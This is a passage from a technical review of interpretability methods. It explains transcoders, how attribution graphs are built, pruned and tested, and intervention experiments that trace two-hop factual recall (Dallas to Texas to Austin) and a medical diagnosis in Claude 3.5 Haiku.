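For most of the larger models, then, researchers have to use PLTs, which seems to be a moderate loss. In the joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally captured more of the path from prompt to output than PLTs at a given sparsity on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even when both had about the same number of parameters, but PLTs weren't dramatically worse.

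One attempt to close the gap is the skip transcoder, a PLT with an added linear map from the MLP's input to its output. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls these skip connections "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for attribution graphs. In the joint replication, however, they reduced reconstruction error in both models but improved the graphs only for Llama. Their value probably depends on the model, and lower reconstruction error alone is a poor reason to choose them.

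### What it costs to train one

A free online GPU with 15 GB of memory is enough to use an existing transcoder with Gemma 2 2B. Training a CLT takes far more computing resources, mainly because of the decoders. With a fixed number of features per layer, the number of decoder parameters grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

In *CLT-Forge*, which presents an open library for training CLTs, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features at each of the model's 16 layers. Features at the first layer write to 16 layers, those at the second to 15, and so on, so the CLT needs 136 sets of decoder vectors, compared with 16 for PLTs. With 2,048 entries per vector, the CLT has about 20 billion parameters, or roughly 20 for every parameter in the model it describes. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 data-centre GPUs.

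Storage is another obstacle, because training needs the inputs and outputs of every MLP for every token. Saving these for the Llama run would have taken about 20 terabytes, which Draye and colleagues compressed to about 4. Their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama explained roughly 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, about the same as the Haiku CLT or somewhat less.

The compute needed to train a CLT rises quickly with model size. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 H100-hours for a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 for one with 5 million features and three times as many training tokens on the 9B version. They found that CLTs did at least as well as PLTs for the same training compute, because a CLT needs far fewer features to reach a given quality.

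The models in the coverage table are much smaller than those with the best results on multi-hop questions. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron are open, but these releases include no transcoders for them. Outsiders can't train transcoders for Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-6 Astra because they can't access the activations.

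## How an attribution graph is computed, pruned and tested

An attribution graph explains one predicted token on one prompt. In their joint replication, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, the record of one run of a computer program. The graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Researchers build the graph by rewriting one forward pass as a set of sums and then removing the terms that matter least. The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which they can test by changing that model's activations.

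### Rewriting a forward pass as sums

To build the local replacement model described earlier, researchers record one run of the original model on the prompt, swap each MLP for its transcoder features and add an error term at every layer and token position:

ε(ℓ) = m(ℓ) − m̂(ℓ)

Here m(ℓ) is the MLP's recorded output and m̂(ℓ) is the transcoder's estimate of it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that these errors are specific to one input, so they must be computed again for each new prompt.

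The researchers then freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their recorded values. Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size. A Texas signal of strength 2 becomes 0.2 in a vector of size 10, but 0.1 if an unrelated signal raises the size to 20, so its effect depends on everything else in the vector. Fixing the divisor at 10 removes this dependence, and freezing the attention patterns likewise fixes the weights between positions. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold.

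Because attention is frozen, the graph can show what attention carried from "Dallas" to "is", but not why the model attended to "Dallas". Newer graphs on Neuronpedia address this by adding attention nodes.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

- An embedding node stands for one token of the prompt and has no incoming edges.
- A feature node stands for one active feature at one token position. The same Texas feature at "Dallas" and at "is" makes two nodes.
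- An error node stands for the error term at one layer and position. It has no incoming edges either, so a path that leads back to it stops there.
- A logit node stands for a candidate next token.

The circuit-tracer library includes enough of the most likely next tokens in an attribution graph to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025).

Error nodes can matter a great deal. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites an experiment on an earlier type of feature graph. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

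An edge gives a source's direct contribution to a target. For two features s and t:

edge(s→t) = z_s × w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e_t

In these formulas, z_s is the source's activation, d_s(ℓ) is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads. J(ℓ→t) is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix that maps a signal from the source's position at layer ℓ to the target's position and layer.

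The Jacobian sums the signal's contributions along every path that doesn't pass through an MLP. At each layer, the signal either stays in the residual stream at its own position or moves to a later position through an attention head. The head applies a fixed linear map to the signal and multiplies the result by the attention weight recorded on this prompt.

For example, suppose a Texas feature at "Dallas" has an activation of 5, and an attention head at "is" gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.4. A "say Austin" feature pushes the model to output "Austin". After the head's linear map, the Texas feature's decoder vector has a dot product of 2 with the "say Austin" feature's encoder vector. The edge from Texas to "say Austin" is then 5 × 0.4 × 2 = 4. If the attention weight were 0.2, the edge would be 2.

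When a signal travels only through the residual stream, w(s→t) equals the fixed product of decoder and encoder vectors from the previous section, summed over the layers in between. Researchers call this sum the virtual weight.

Embedding and error nodes have no activation or decoder, so the formula uses their own vectors instead. For a logit node, the target vector is the token's output vector minus the average output vector across the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes signals that raise every token's score equally and so don't change the probabilities.

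The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the number it computes before applying its threshold:

h_t = Σ_s edge(s→t)

Some transcoders add a constant offset. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that a node's attribution equals the sum of its incoming edges if the transcoders make no errors. Ameisen and colleagues later removed the need for this assumption by adding error nodes to the graph.

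Suppose a Texas feature receives 3 from the token "Dallas" and 1 from an error node. Its pre-activation is 4, and if its threshold is 2, its activation is also 4. But if the threshold were 3.5, removing the error node would switch the feature off, even though that node supplies only a quarter of the input. The activation therefore doesn't divide neatly among the sources, while the pre-activation does because it is the sum of their inputs. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to image generators, uses the pre-activation for this reason and because it still carries information when a feature is inactive.

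One backward pass through the frozen model gives all the edges into one target, so building a graph takes about one backward pass per active feature. Long prompts activate many features. By default, circuit-tracer computes incoming edges for at most 7,500 feature nodes, according to its PyPI page. With that limit, tracing a prompt took seconds on the smallest Qwen3 model in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and a minute or two on the 14-billion-parameter one. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) keep graphs of long conversations small in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* by averaging activations over each speaker's turn, which gives one set of nodes per turn instead of one per token.

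### Following influence back to the prompt

A single edge can understate how much a feature matters, because the feature may act mainly through other features. To compare the nodes that feed into a target, researchers take the absolute value of each edge weight, then divide it by the sum of these values over all edges into that target.

| Target | Source | Edge | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
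| Texas | "Dallas" token | 3 | 0.75 |
| Texas | error node | 1 | 0.25 |
| Say a capital | "capital" token | 2 | 1 |
| Say Austin | Texas | 4 | 0.5 |
| Say Austin | say a capital | 3 | 0.375 |
| Say Austin | "Dallas" token | 1 | 0.125 |
| Austin logit | say Austin | 6 | 0.6 |
| Austin logit | Texas | 2 | 0.2 |
| Austin logit | say a capital | 2 | 0.2 |

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. Texas supplies 0.2 of the Austin logit directly. It also supplies half the input to "say Austin", which supplies 0.6 of the logit, so this path adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The influence of Texas is therefore 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

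The influence of the "Dallas" token is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 through Texas and 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.075 through the edge that bypasses Texas, for a total of 0.45. In this graph, about five-sixths of the token's influence passes through Texas, the bridge entity. The error node's influence is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

Real graphs have far too many paths to add up by hand. Researchers put the shares into a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A² then contains the total strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix B adds them all together:

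B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix. The series is finite because edges only run forward through the model, so no path can loop. The longest path in the example has three steps (from "Dallas" to Texas to "say Austin" to the logit), so A⁴ contains only zeros. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the logit's row of B. If the graph has several logits, researchers average their rows, weighting each by its token's probability.

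Influence is a useful guide to which nodes deserve attention, but it does not predict how much the output would change if a node were removed. The method uses absolute values, so an edge that suppresses a feature counts as much as an equally strong edge that activates it. For example, a feature with inputs of +10 and −9 has a pre-activation of only 1, but the two sources get shares of about 0.53 and 0.47.

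### Measuring how much the errors contribute

Following every path backwards, one eventually arrives at a token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from tokens:

replacement score = token influence / (token influence + error influence)

In the example, "Dallas" has an influence of 0.45, "capital" has 0.425 and the error node has 0.125. The replacement score is 0.875.

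The completeness score is the share of nodes' immediate inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with inputs weighted by the influence of the node receiving them. In the example, these weights are 0.5 for Texas, 0.425 for "say a capital", 0.6 for "say Austin" and 1 for the logit, for a total of 2.525. Error nodes supply 0.125 of this total, so the completeness score is about 0.95.

The replacement score falls faster than the completeness score because errors build up along a path. If every node received a tenth of its input from errors, the completeness score would be 0.9 regardless of path length. But over a four-step path, only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the influence would trace back to the prompt.

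Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The CLT graph scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. For PLTs with the same total number of features, the scores are 0.78 and 0.37. CLTs also did better on average over a larger set of prompts.

The two graphs therefore explain nearly the same share of the inputs at each step, and most of the gap in replacement scores probably comes from the longer PLT paths. The average path lengths reported earlier for a capital-city analogy were 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. As a rough check, raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, both close to the actual scores. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

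A graph can also score better by leaving out a real step, because the score measures how much of the graph leads back to the prompt, not whether the intermediate steps are correct. Suppose another transcoder had no Texas feature, and its graph ran directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin" and then to the logit, with no error nodes. Its replacement score would be 1, higher than the 0.875 of the graph that includes Texas.

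For open CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These are much higher than the scores for the "telephone" prompt, but the models and prompts differ, so the difference doesn't show that the open CLTs are better.

A higher replacement score doesn't always mean better predictions either. In the joint replication, the researchers fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to make the full replacement model, which has no error terms, predict more like the original. The gap between the two models' predictions, measured by KL divergence, shrank from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

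### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, researchers rank the nodes by influence and keep the smallest set that accounts for 80% of the total. They then recalculate each edge's share of the input to its target, counting only the remaining nodes, and multiply that share by the target's influence to score the edge. They keep the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

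Dunefsky and colleagues had used a greedier search, which worked backwards from a chosen feature and kept only a fixed number of the strongest paths at each length. Ranking by influence accounts for all paths, so a feature that acts through many weak paths is more likely to stay in the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues describe their pruning thresholds as arbitrary, a compromise between keeping important paths and making the graph readable. They show how the thresholds affect the graph for a prompt in which the model had to complete the acronym of an invented organisation, the International Advanced Security Group.

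| Node threshold | Completeness score | Nodes left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

Pruning lowers the completeness score because the removed nodes count as errors. In the joint replication, the researchers add each removed node's output to the error node at the same layer and position. Removing features that are hard to interpret therefore can't by itself improve a graph's score.

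The pruning threshold can determine whether a shortcut appears in the graph. In the invented Dallas graph, the four most influential nodes besides the logit account for 78% of the influence, so an 80% node threshold keeps a fifth and drops only the error node. Among the remaining edges, the direct one from "Dallas" to "say Austin" accounts for 3% of the total score. A 98% edge threshold keeps it, because the other edges add up to only 97%. A 95% threshold, the value in the sample code that Hanna and colleagues published, removes it and leaves only the two-step route. The absence of a shortcut from a pruned graph is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

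Researchers can also get smaller graphs by training transcoders that activate fewer features. The joint replication found that combining this with pruning worked better than relying entirely on either one. It recommends training transcoders with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph usually still contains several features with nearly the same meaning. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. They grouped these features into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes.

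This duplication arises partly because transcoders often learn features that are narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They found no feature that was active on all twelve, only "say during" features that were each active on some. Features also became narrower as the CLT grew. A search for one Texas feature that is active whenever the model uses Texas could fail for the same reason.

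Deciding which features belong together takes human judgement. Researchers may group features that respond to similar text, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on what they want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a group to promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically, by decoder vectors or connections, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering method to reduce the manual work.

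The groups, called supernodes, can include features with mixed meanings. In a graph about Michael Jordan, one feature in the supernode for his name responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues included it because it was relevant on that prompt. This is reasonable for explaining one answer, but a supernode's label may then describe only part of what its features do.

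Researchers can mislabel features even when they are careful. On addition problems, Ameisen and colleagues could check a feature against every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied on text samples. For example, they had thought one feature was for any sum ending in 5, but it was for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Questions about cities and states have no complete table of inputs, so researchers can't find such mistakes this way.

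To draw an edge between two supernodes, researchers average the share of input that each feature in the target supernode receives from the source supernode. They weight each feature by the share of its input that comes from outside its own supernode. Suppose a Texas supernode has two features. One receives 90% of its input from "Dallas" and none from the other Texas feature. The other receives 20% from "Dallas" and 80% from its partner. The plain average contribution of "Dallas" is 55%, but the weighted average is (1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 1.2, or about 78%. Without the weighting, a feature that gets most of its input from its partner would make the outside source's contribution look too small.

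The final diagram usually shows only a few supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to compute replacement and completeness scores for these diagrams, because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. A diagram with a clear path from Dallas to Texas to Austin can therefore leave out much of what produced the answer, even if the graph it came from has a high score.

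### Changing features in the original model

The scores describe the local replacement model, so researchers need to intervene on the original model to find out whether it works the same way. They change a feature's activation, convert the change into vectors with the feature's decoders, and add these vectors to the original model's MLP outputs.

A cross-layer feature makes this harder because it writes to many layers. If researchers added all its decoder vectors during a forward pass, they could count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 2's output affects layer 3's output in the original model. Changing layer 2's output already changes layer 3's, and adding the decoder vector for layer 3 would change it again.

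Constrained patching avoids this. The researchers choose a range of layers, calculate the changed MLP outputs for that range in advance, and fix the outputs at those values. After the last layer in the range, the original MLPs run normally and can respond to the change. Attention patterns stay frozen at their original values throughout, so these experiments don't test how the change would affect attention.

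The range of layers has to end before the features whose response the researchers want to measure. On the "DAG" prompt, the features for "Analytics" act mainly through later features in layers 13 and above. If the range covers all those layers, the later features can't respond, so the measured effect shrinks even if "Analytics" matters just as much.

Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range so that they also respond to the change. This captures more of the change's effects, but errors can accumulate through repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph, but circuit-tracer uses iterative patching by default, so users have to select the constrained version themselves.

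Some results of constrained patching are certain in advance. In the invented Dallas graph, suppose researchers reverse the sign of the Texas activation and end the patching range at the layer where "say Austin" reads its input. The edge from Texas to "say Austin" changes from 4 to −4, and the pre-activation of "say Austin" falls from 8 to 0. These changes are guaranteed because the experiment uses the same decoder vectors, encoder vectors and frozen attention that defined the edge. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such direct effects come "for free". A chart showing that suppressing Texas also suppresses "say Austin" may therefore look like confirmation of the graph, even though it only repeats the calculation behind it.

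The later effects are a real test of the graph. It predicts that the Austin logit will fall by 4 directly, because its edge from Texas changes from 2 to −2, and by another 6 because "say Austin" is now off. The first drop again follows almost automatically from the edge. The second depends on the original model's later MLPs, which contain no "say Austin" feature and may respond to the missing Texas signal differently than the graph predicts. If the logit fell by only 4, the claim that Texas works through "say Austin" would have failed, even though the answer had become less likely.

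Effects on the output are more informative when they change the answer in a specific way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the features for a final digit of 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last place. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the idea that the model computes the last digit by a separate route, but the graph didn't predict exactly how that route would behave after the change.

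Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching to replace Texas with California in Gemma 2 2B, on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their values on a matching prompt about Oakland. The patch covered layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. So the state features can change the answer, but the California features might promote "Sacramento" directly, without the later steps in the graph.

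These changes are often large, so the results should be interpreted with some caution. Setting a feature to zero often has too little effect to change the answer, so researchers reverse it or push it well beyond its usual range. On the "DAG" prompt, reversing one group of features at normal strength barely affected the output, and a clear effect appeared only at five times that strength. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc and suspect that they need large changes because their features capture only part of each mechanism. Such large changes could also produce effects that don't occur in the normal forward pass.

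They also tended to report the layer range that produced the largest effect. This makes sense for testing whether an effect exists, but it exaggerates its typical size. Fixing the range and strength in advance, and applying equally strong changes to unrelated features, would give a fairer comparison. In a broader check on 20 prompts, they did fix the range in advance, and the influence between features still agreed fairly well with the effects of removing them.

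## Graphs of single prompts: Michael Jordan, Dallas and Oakland

Answering a question that joins two facts takes two lookups, each similar to recalling a single fact, so a graph of single-fact recall helps explain the Dallas graph. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in their 18-layer research model. The model assigned probabilities of 65% to "basketball", 6.6% to "golf" and 2.1% to "football".

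### Recalling one fact

The graph has two main parallel paths that meet at the output. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and activates features for sport, then "say a sport" features, which raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at the name. Features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities activate features for discussions of basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower the score of "football".

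An invented example shows how two such paths can produce the right answer by addition. Suppose the "say a sport" features add 3 to the logits of both "basketball" and "football", while the Jordan features add 3 to "basketball" and 2 to "Chicago". Only "basketball" gets support from both paths, so its total is 6, compared with 3 for "football" and 2 for "Chicago", and the softmax gives it a probability of about 94%. With the sport path alone, "basketball" would tie with "football", and with the Jordan path alone, it would be only 1 logit ahead of "Chicago".

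The real graph is messier. Ameisen and colleagues show the connections of one basketball feature at the last token, "of". Its strongest input, 0.20 on the graph's scale, comes from another basketball feature at an earlier token. Eleven features in the Jordan group together add about 0.30, including one that responds to both "Jordan" and "conditioner", especially after "air". Features for "play" and "sport" supply less than 0.1, so this feature depends mainly on the person. It lowers the score of "basketball" by 0.012, but it lowers "football", "hockey" and "baseball" by 0.038 to 0.045, so it still raises "basketball" relative to the other sports.

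Some groups, including the Jordan group, also have edges that run directly to the "basketball" logit. Only attention heads and the residual stream carry the signal along these edges, so attention turns information about Jordan into support for "basketball" without the signal passing through later MLPs. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Geva and colleagues that some attention heads store subject-to-answer pairs in their weights.

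Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by reversing the sign of every feature in a group. Reversing either the sport group or the Jordan group had a large effect on the basketball logit but a smaller one on the other group, as expected of parallel paths. Reversing the basketball-discussion features in the middle of the Jordan path also had a large effect on the logit. Constrained patching automatically produces part of the separation between the groups, so the effects on the logit are better evidence that the original model uses both kinds of information.

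In a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles names it doesn't know, Lindsey and colleagues asked it which sport Jordan plays and found the same two pathways, so the pattern is not limited to the small research model. But it involves only one hop, since the basketball features in the middle of the graph represent the answer, not a separate fact needed to find it.

### The Dallas graph

Claude 3.5 Haiku assigns a 98% probability to "Austin" as the completion of "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey and colleagues sorted the main features in the graph for this prompt into six supernodes. The "capital", "state" and "Dallas" supernodes correspond to words in the prompt, though the "capital" supernode covers more than the English word. Four of its features respond most strongly to the exact word "capital". Another also responds to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong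 province, and another to words for "capital" in Turkish, Hindi, Indonesian and German.

The Texas supernode represents the unstated bridge entity. Its features respond to various contexts involving the state, such as Texan law and government, and none is specific to Dallas or Austin. The researchers labelled the group "Texas" because that is what its features have in common. One feature's connection to law hardly matters on this prompt, because its link to Texas is the useful part. But the graph contains no single general Texas feature, so the single intermediate step in the diagram is partly a result of the grouping.

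The remaining two supernodes make the model more likely to output particular words. The "say a capital" features mostly promote the names of capitals. One favours US state capitals, while another favours national capitals but is most active on lists of US states. A third seems to promote unrelated words, but the researchers included it because it often becomes active just before the name of a national capital. The "say Austin" group includes a feature that responds to landmarks in central Texas and promotes "Austin" more than any other word.

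The Dallas features, with some help from the state features, activate the Texas group, and the capital features activate the "say a capital" group. Both groups then raise the score of "Austin", partly through direct edges to the logit and partly by activating the "say Austin" features.

The second hop therefore looks much like the Jordan graph, with Texas in the role of Jordan and "say a capital" in the role of "say a sport". The important difference is that Jordan's name is in the prompt, whereas the model has to work out Texas from Dallas.

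The graph also has a shortcut, an edge straight from Dallas to "say Austin", alongside the route through Texas. Biologists call this pattern a coherent feedforward loop, in which one component promotes another both directly and through an intermediate. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms of some kind on almost every prompt they examined. Since both routes can contribute to the answer, the important question is how much it depends on each. The existence of an edge doesn't show this.

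The edge might partly reflect a step through Texas rather than a pure shortcut. A cross-layer feature can write different things to different layers, so a Dallas feature could carry some Texas information into later layers without activating a separate Texas feature. The graph would show this as a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

The full graph also contains features that work against the answer. One late feature becomes active when "Austin" is the likely next word and lowers that word's score. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure of the features' exact role.

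### Suppressing one group at a time

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by setting the features in one supernode to −2 times their normal values and letting the original model produce an answer. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. The table gives the figures they report for five such tests. The last column compares the activation of other groups with its normal level.

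| Suppressed group | Probability of "Austin" | Other likely outputs | Effect on other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | none above 1% | none |
| Dallas | not among the top outputs | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% | Texas and "say Austin" fall to 0% |
| State | 91% | "the" 1%, Texas 1% | none falls below 41% |
| Capital | 2% or less | Texas 66%, "the" 6% | "say a capital" and "say Austin" fall to 5% or less |
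| Texas | 6% | "located" 8%, "not" 7% | "say Austin" falls to 21% |
| Say a capital | 1% | Texas 76%, Houston 3% | "say Austin" falls to 18% |

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model still named state capitals, but the wrong ones, because it had lost the information about which state was meant. When they suppressed the capital features, the model answered "Texas", because it still had the information about the state but not the request for a capital. Both results fit the additive picture well, since removing one source of support left the words that the other source supports.

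Suppressing the request for a capital made the model answer "Texas" and lowered the probability of "Austin" to 2% or less. This is especially useful evidence that the features researchers label "Texas" represent the state. If they were really features for "Austin", which often appears with "Texas", then "Austin" should have remained a strong candidate. Some of the small models described earlier also named the place instead of its capital without any intervention, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. In both cases the model seems to have found the bridge entity and then failed to take the second step.

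Another case from Lindsey and colleagues suggests why a model might give its intermediate result as the answer. Haiku correctly completes the expression "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features that add 4 and 5 raise the score of "9" as an output, and they also help activate the features that multiply 3 by 9. Other features detect that the sum is only one step in a longer calculation, and they activate a feature that seems to mark the 9 as an intermediate result and lowers its score as an output. This effect is weak in the graph, and the strongest signals against "9" come from error nodes, so it is still unclear how the model normally avoids outputting an intermediate result too early.

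The result for Texas is harder to interpret. With the group suppressed, the model spread its probability over words such as "located" and "not", with no word above 11%. The "say a capital" features stayed at full strength, so another state capital would have been a reasonable prediction, as happened with Dallas. The Texas features may also carry information common to all US states, so that reversing them pushes the model away from every state capital. But the scattered output could also mean that the intervention damaged the computation.

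The intervention also did more than switch the Texas features off. It set them to −2 times their normal value, which is three times as large a change. "Austin" fell from 98% to 6%, a drop of about 6.6 in log-odds (the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement). If the effect were proportional to the change, switching the features off would cause only a third of that drop and leave "Austin" at about 84%. This is a rough estimate, because features have thresholds and the real effect may not be proportional. Still, the experiment does not rule out that the shortcut, or Texas information that the transcoder missed, could supply much of the answer without these features.

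Suppressing Dallas doesn't measure the shortcut either, because both the shortcut and the route through Texas start there. A better test would suppress Dallas while holding the Texas features at their normal level. Any fall in "Austin" would then come from routes that bypass those features. Switching the Texas features off while holding Dallas steady would show how well the model can answer without them.

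### Swapping Texas for other places

A swap tests a more specific prediction: with California in place of Texas, the model should answer "Sacramento".

To find California features, Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is". The graph had the same layout as the Dallas graph, with Oakland, California and "say Sacramento" in place of Dallas, Texas and "say Austin". When they then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

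Lindsey and colleagues repeated this with features from four other prompts, which asked about the state containing Savannah, the province containing Vancouver, the country containing Shanghai and the empire containing Thessaloniki. Each time, they set the Texas features to −2 times their normal value. They report the following strengths and results.

| Features put in place of Texas | City in the source prompt | Strength of injection | New top answer |
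|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

Random damage is very unlikely to produce five correct capitals, so these results are much stronger evidence than the loss of "Austin" when the researchers only suppressed Texas. The five swaps also act as controls for one another. The prompt and the suppression of Texas stayed the same, so the differences between the answers must come from the features the researchers added.

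The model gave the capital each time, which suggests that the rest of the computation was still selecting a capital. If the added features had merely carried over the city from the source prompt, the model should have answered "Oakland" or "Vancouver". If they had promoted the best-known city in each place, "Los Angeles" would have been more likely than "Sacramento", and "Vancouver" more likely than "Victoria".

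The swap also worked more cleanly in Haiku than in Gemma 2 2B, where "Sacramento" reached only 30% despite a stronger injection. The two experiments used different models and different transcoders, so it's unclear which difference caused the gap.

Features for places outside the United States needed an injection four times as strong as features for the two states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the non-US features may fit less naturally into the mechanism the model uses for the original prompt. That is plausible, since the prompt still contained the word "state" and at least one of the "say a capital" features favours US state capitals. But activation strengths aren't directly comparable across groups. The China group might contain fewer of the relevant features than the California group, or weaker ones, so the difference is only weak evidence that the model handles US states separately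 from other places.

The experiment has a weakness in that the researchers took the California features from a graph of how the model produced "Sacramento", so the selection favours features that promote that word. Some of them might do so in any context, without a second lookup. The suppression results are evidence against this for Texas, because the model output "Texas" once the request for a capital was suppressed. A more direct check would inject the California features into a prompt about another property of a state, such as its largest city. The model should then output "Los Angeles" if the features represent California as a bridge entity, but not if they only promote "Sacramento".

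The swaps provide less evidence about the shortcut. The Dallas features remained active, so the direct edge to "say Austin" still had its usual source. But the swaps reversed the Texas features and doubled the California ones, which countered the shortcut's effect much more strongly than in a normal run, so how much the shortcut normally adds remains unknown.

### A diagnosis that the prompt doesn't name

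Lindsey and colleagues found a similar unstated step in a medical question. They described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked Haiku to name one other symptom to check for, and it answered "visual disturbances". Its other likely answer was "proteinuria", or protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that the prompt never mentioned. In the graph, features for the patient's condition activated preeclampsia features, with pregnancy contributing most and blood pressure next. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms, including the two likely answers. The model had also activated features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features,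 Haiku's top answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

This result is more informative than most suppression experiments because the new answer makes sense. The graph already contained a competing diagnosis, and suppressing the leading one produced a question that fits the competitor. Several clues jointly point to preeclampsia in this graph, unlike in the Dallas chain, where Dallas alone is enough to identify Texas. An unstated intermediate step can therefore be the model's best guess from several pieces of evidence as well as the result of a single lookup.

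Other medical graphs were less clear. For a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the ankle swelling and breathlessness, as expected. Features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) also promoted "chest", but they received only weak input from the symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses or relying on looser associations. They also stress that the preeclampsia case was a textbook example with one obvious diagnosis.

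### What a few chosen prompts can establish

Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts, and one good example is enough for that. The Dallas experiments make a strong case that Haiku can identify a state it hasn't named and use it to find a capital within one forward pass, but they don't show how often it does so.

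The researchers estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the rate is hard to measure. That rate describes how often the method worked, not how often the model reasoned in two steps. When a graph was unsatisfying, the model may have used a shortcut, an intermediate fact for which the transcoder had no feature, or an important step in the attention patterns, which the graph takes as given.

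They then chose which successes to present, and describe the result as a biased sample. The bias probably favours clean examples. Dallas, Texas and Austin are familiar names, so the transcoder is likely to have features for all of them, and the question has one obvious intermediate step. A chain through an obscure town or a year might produce a much less readable graph even if the model solved it in the same way. Haiku also did very poorly on Greenblatt's two-hop questions, so the mechanism it uses for Dallas evidently doesn't work for every pair of facts it knows.

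The researchers tried to run interventions only after choosing a case to study, so that they wouldn't select prompts because the interventions had worked. This makes the swap results more convincing than the graphs alone, since the swaps could have failed.

Even a successful graph covers only part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues compared graphs for simple prompts in English, French and Chinese, including "The capital of Peru is". In all three languages, the route to "Lima" ran through shared features for Peru, capitals and "say Lima". Across this and two similar prompts, the shared features made up 0.8% to 2.6% of the nodes and carried 10% to 58% of the paths, so on some prompts most paths bypassed these readable features.

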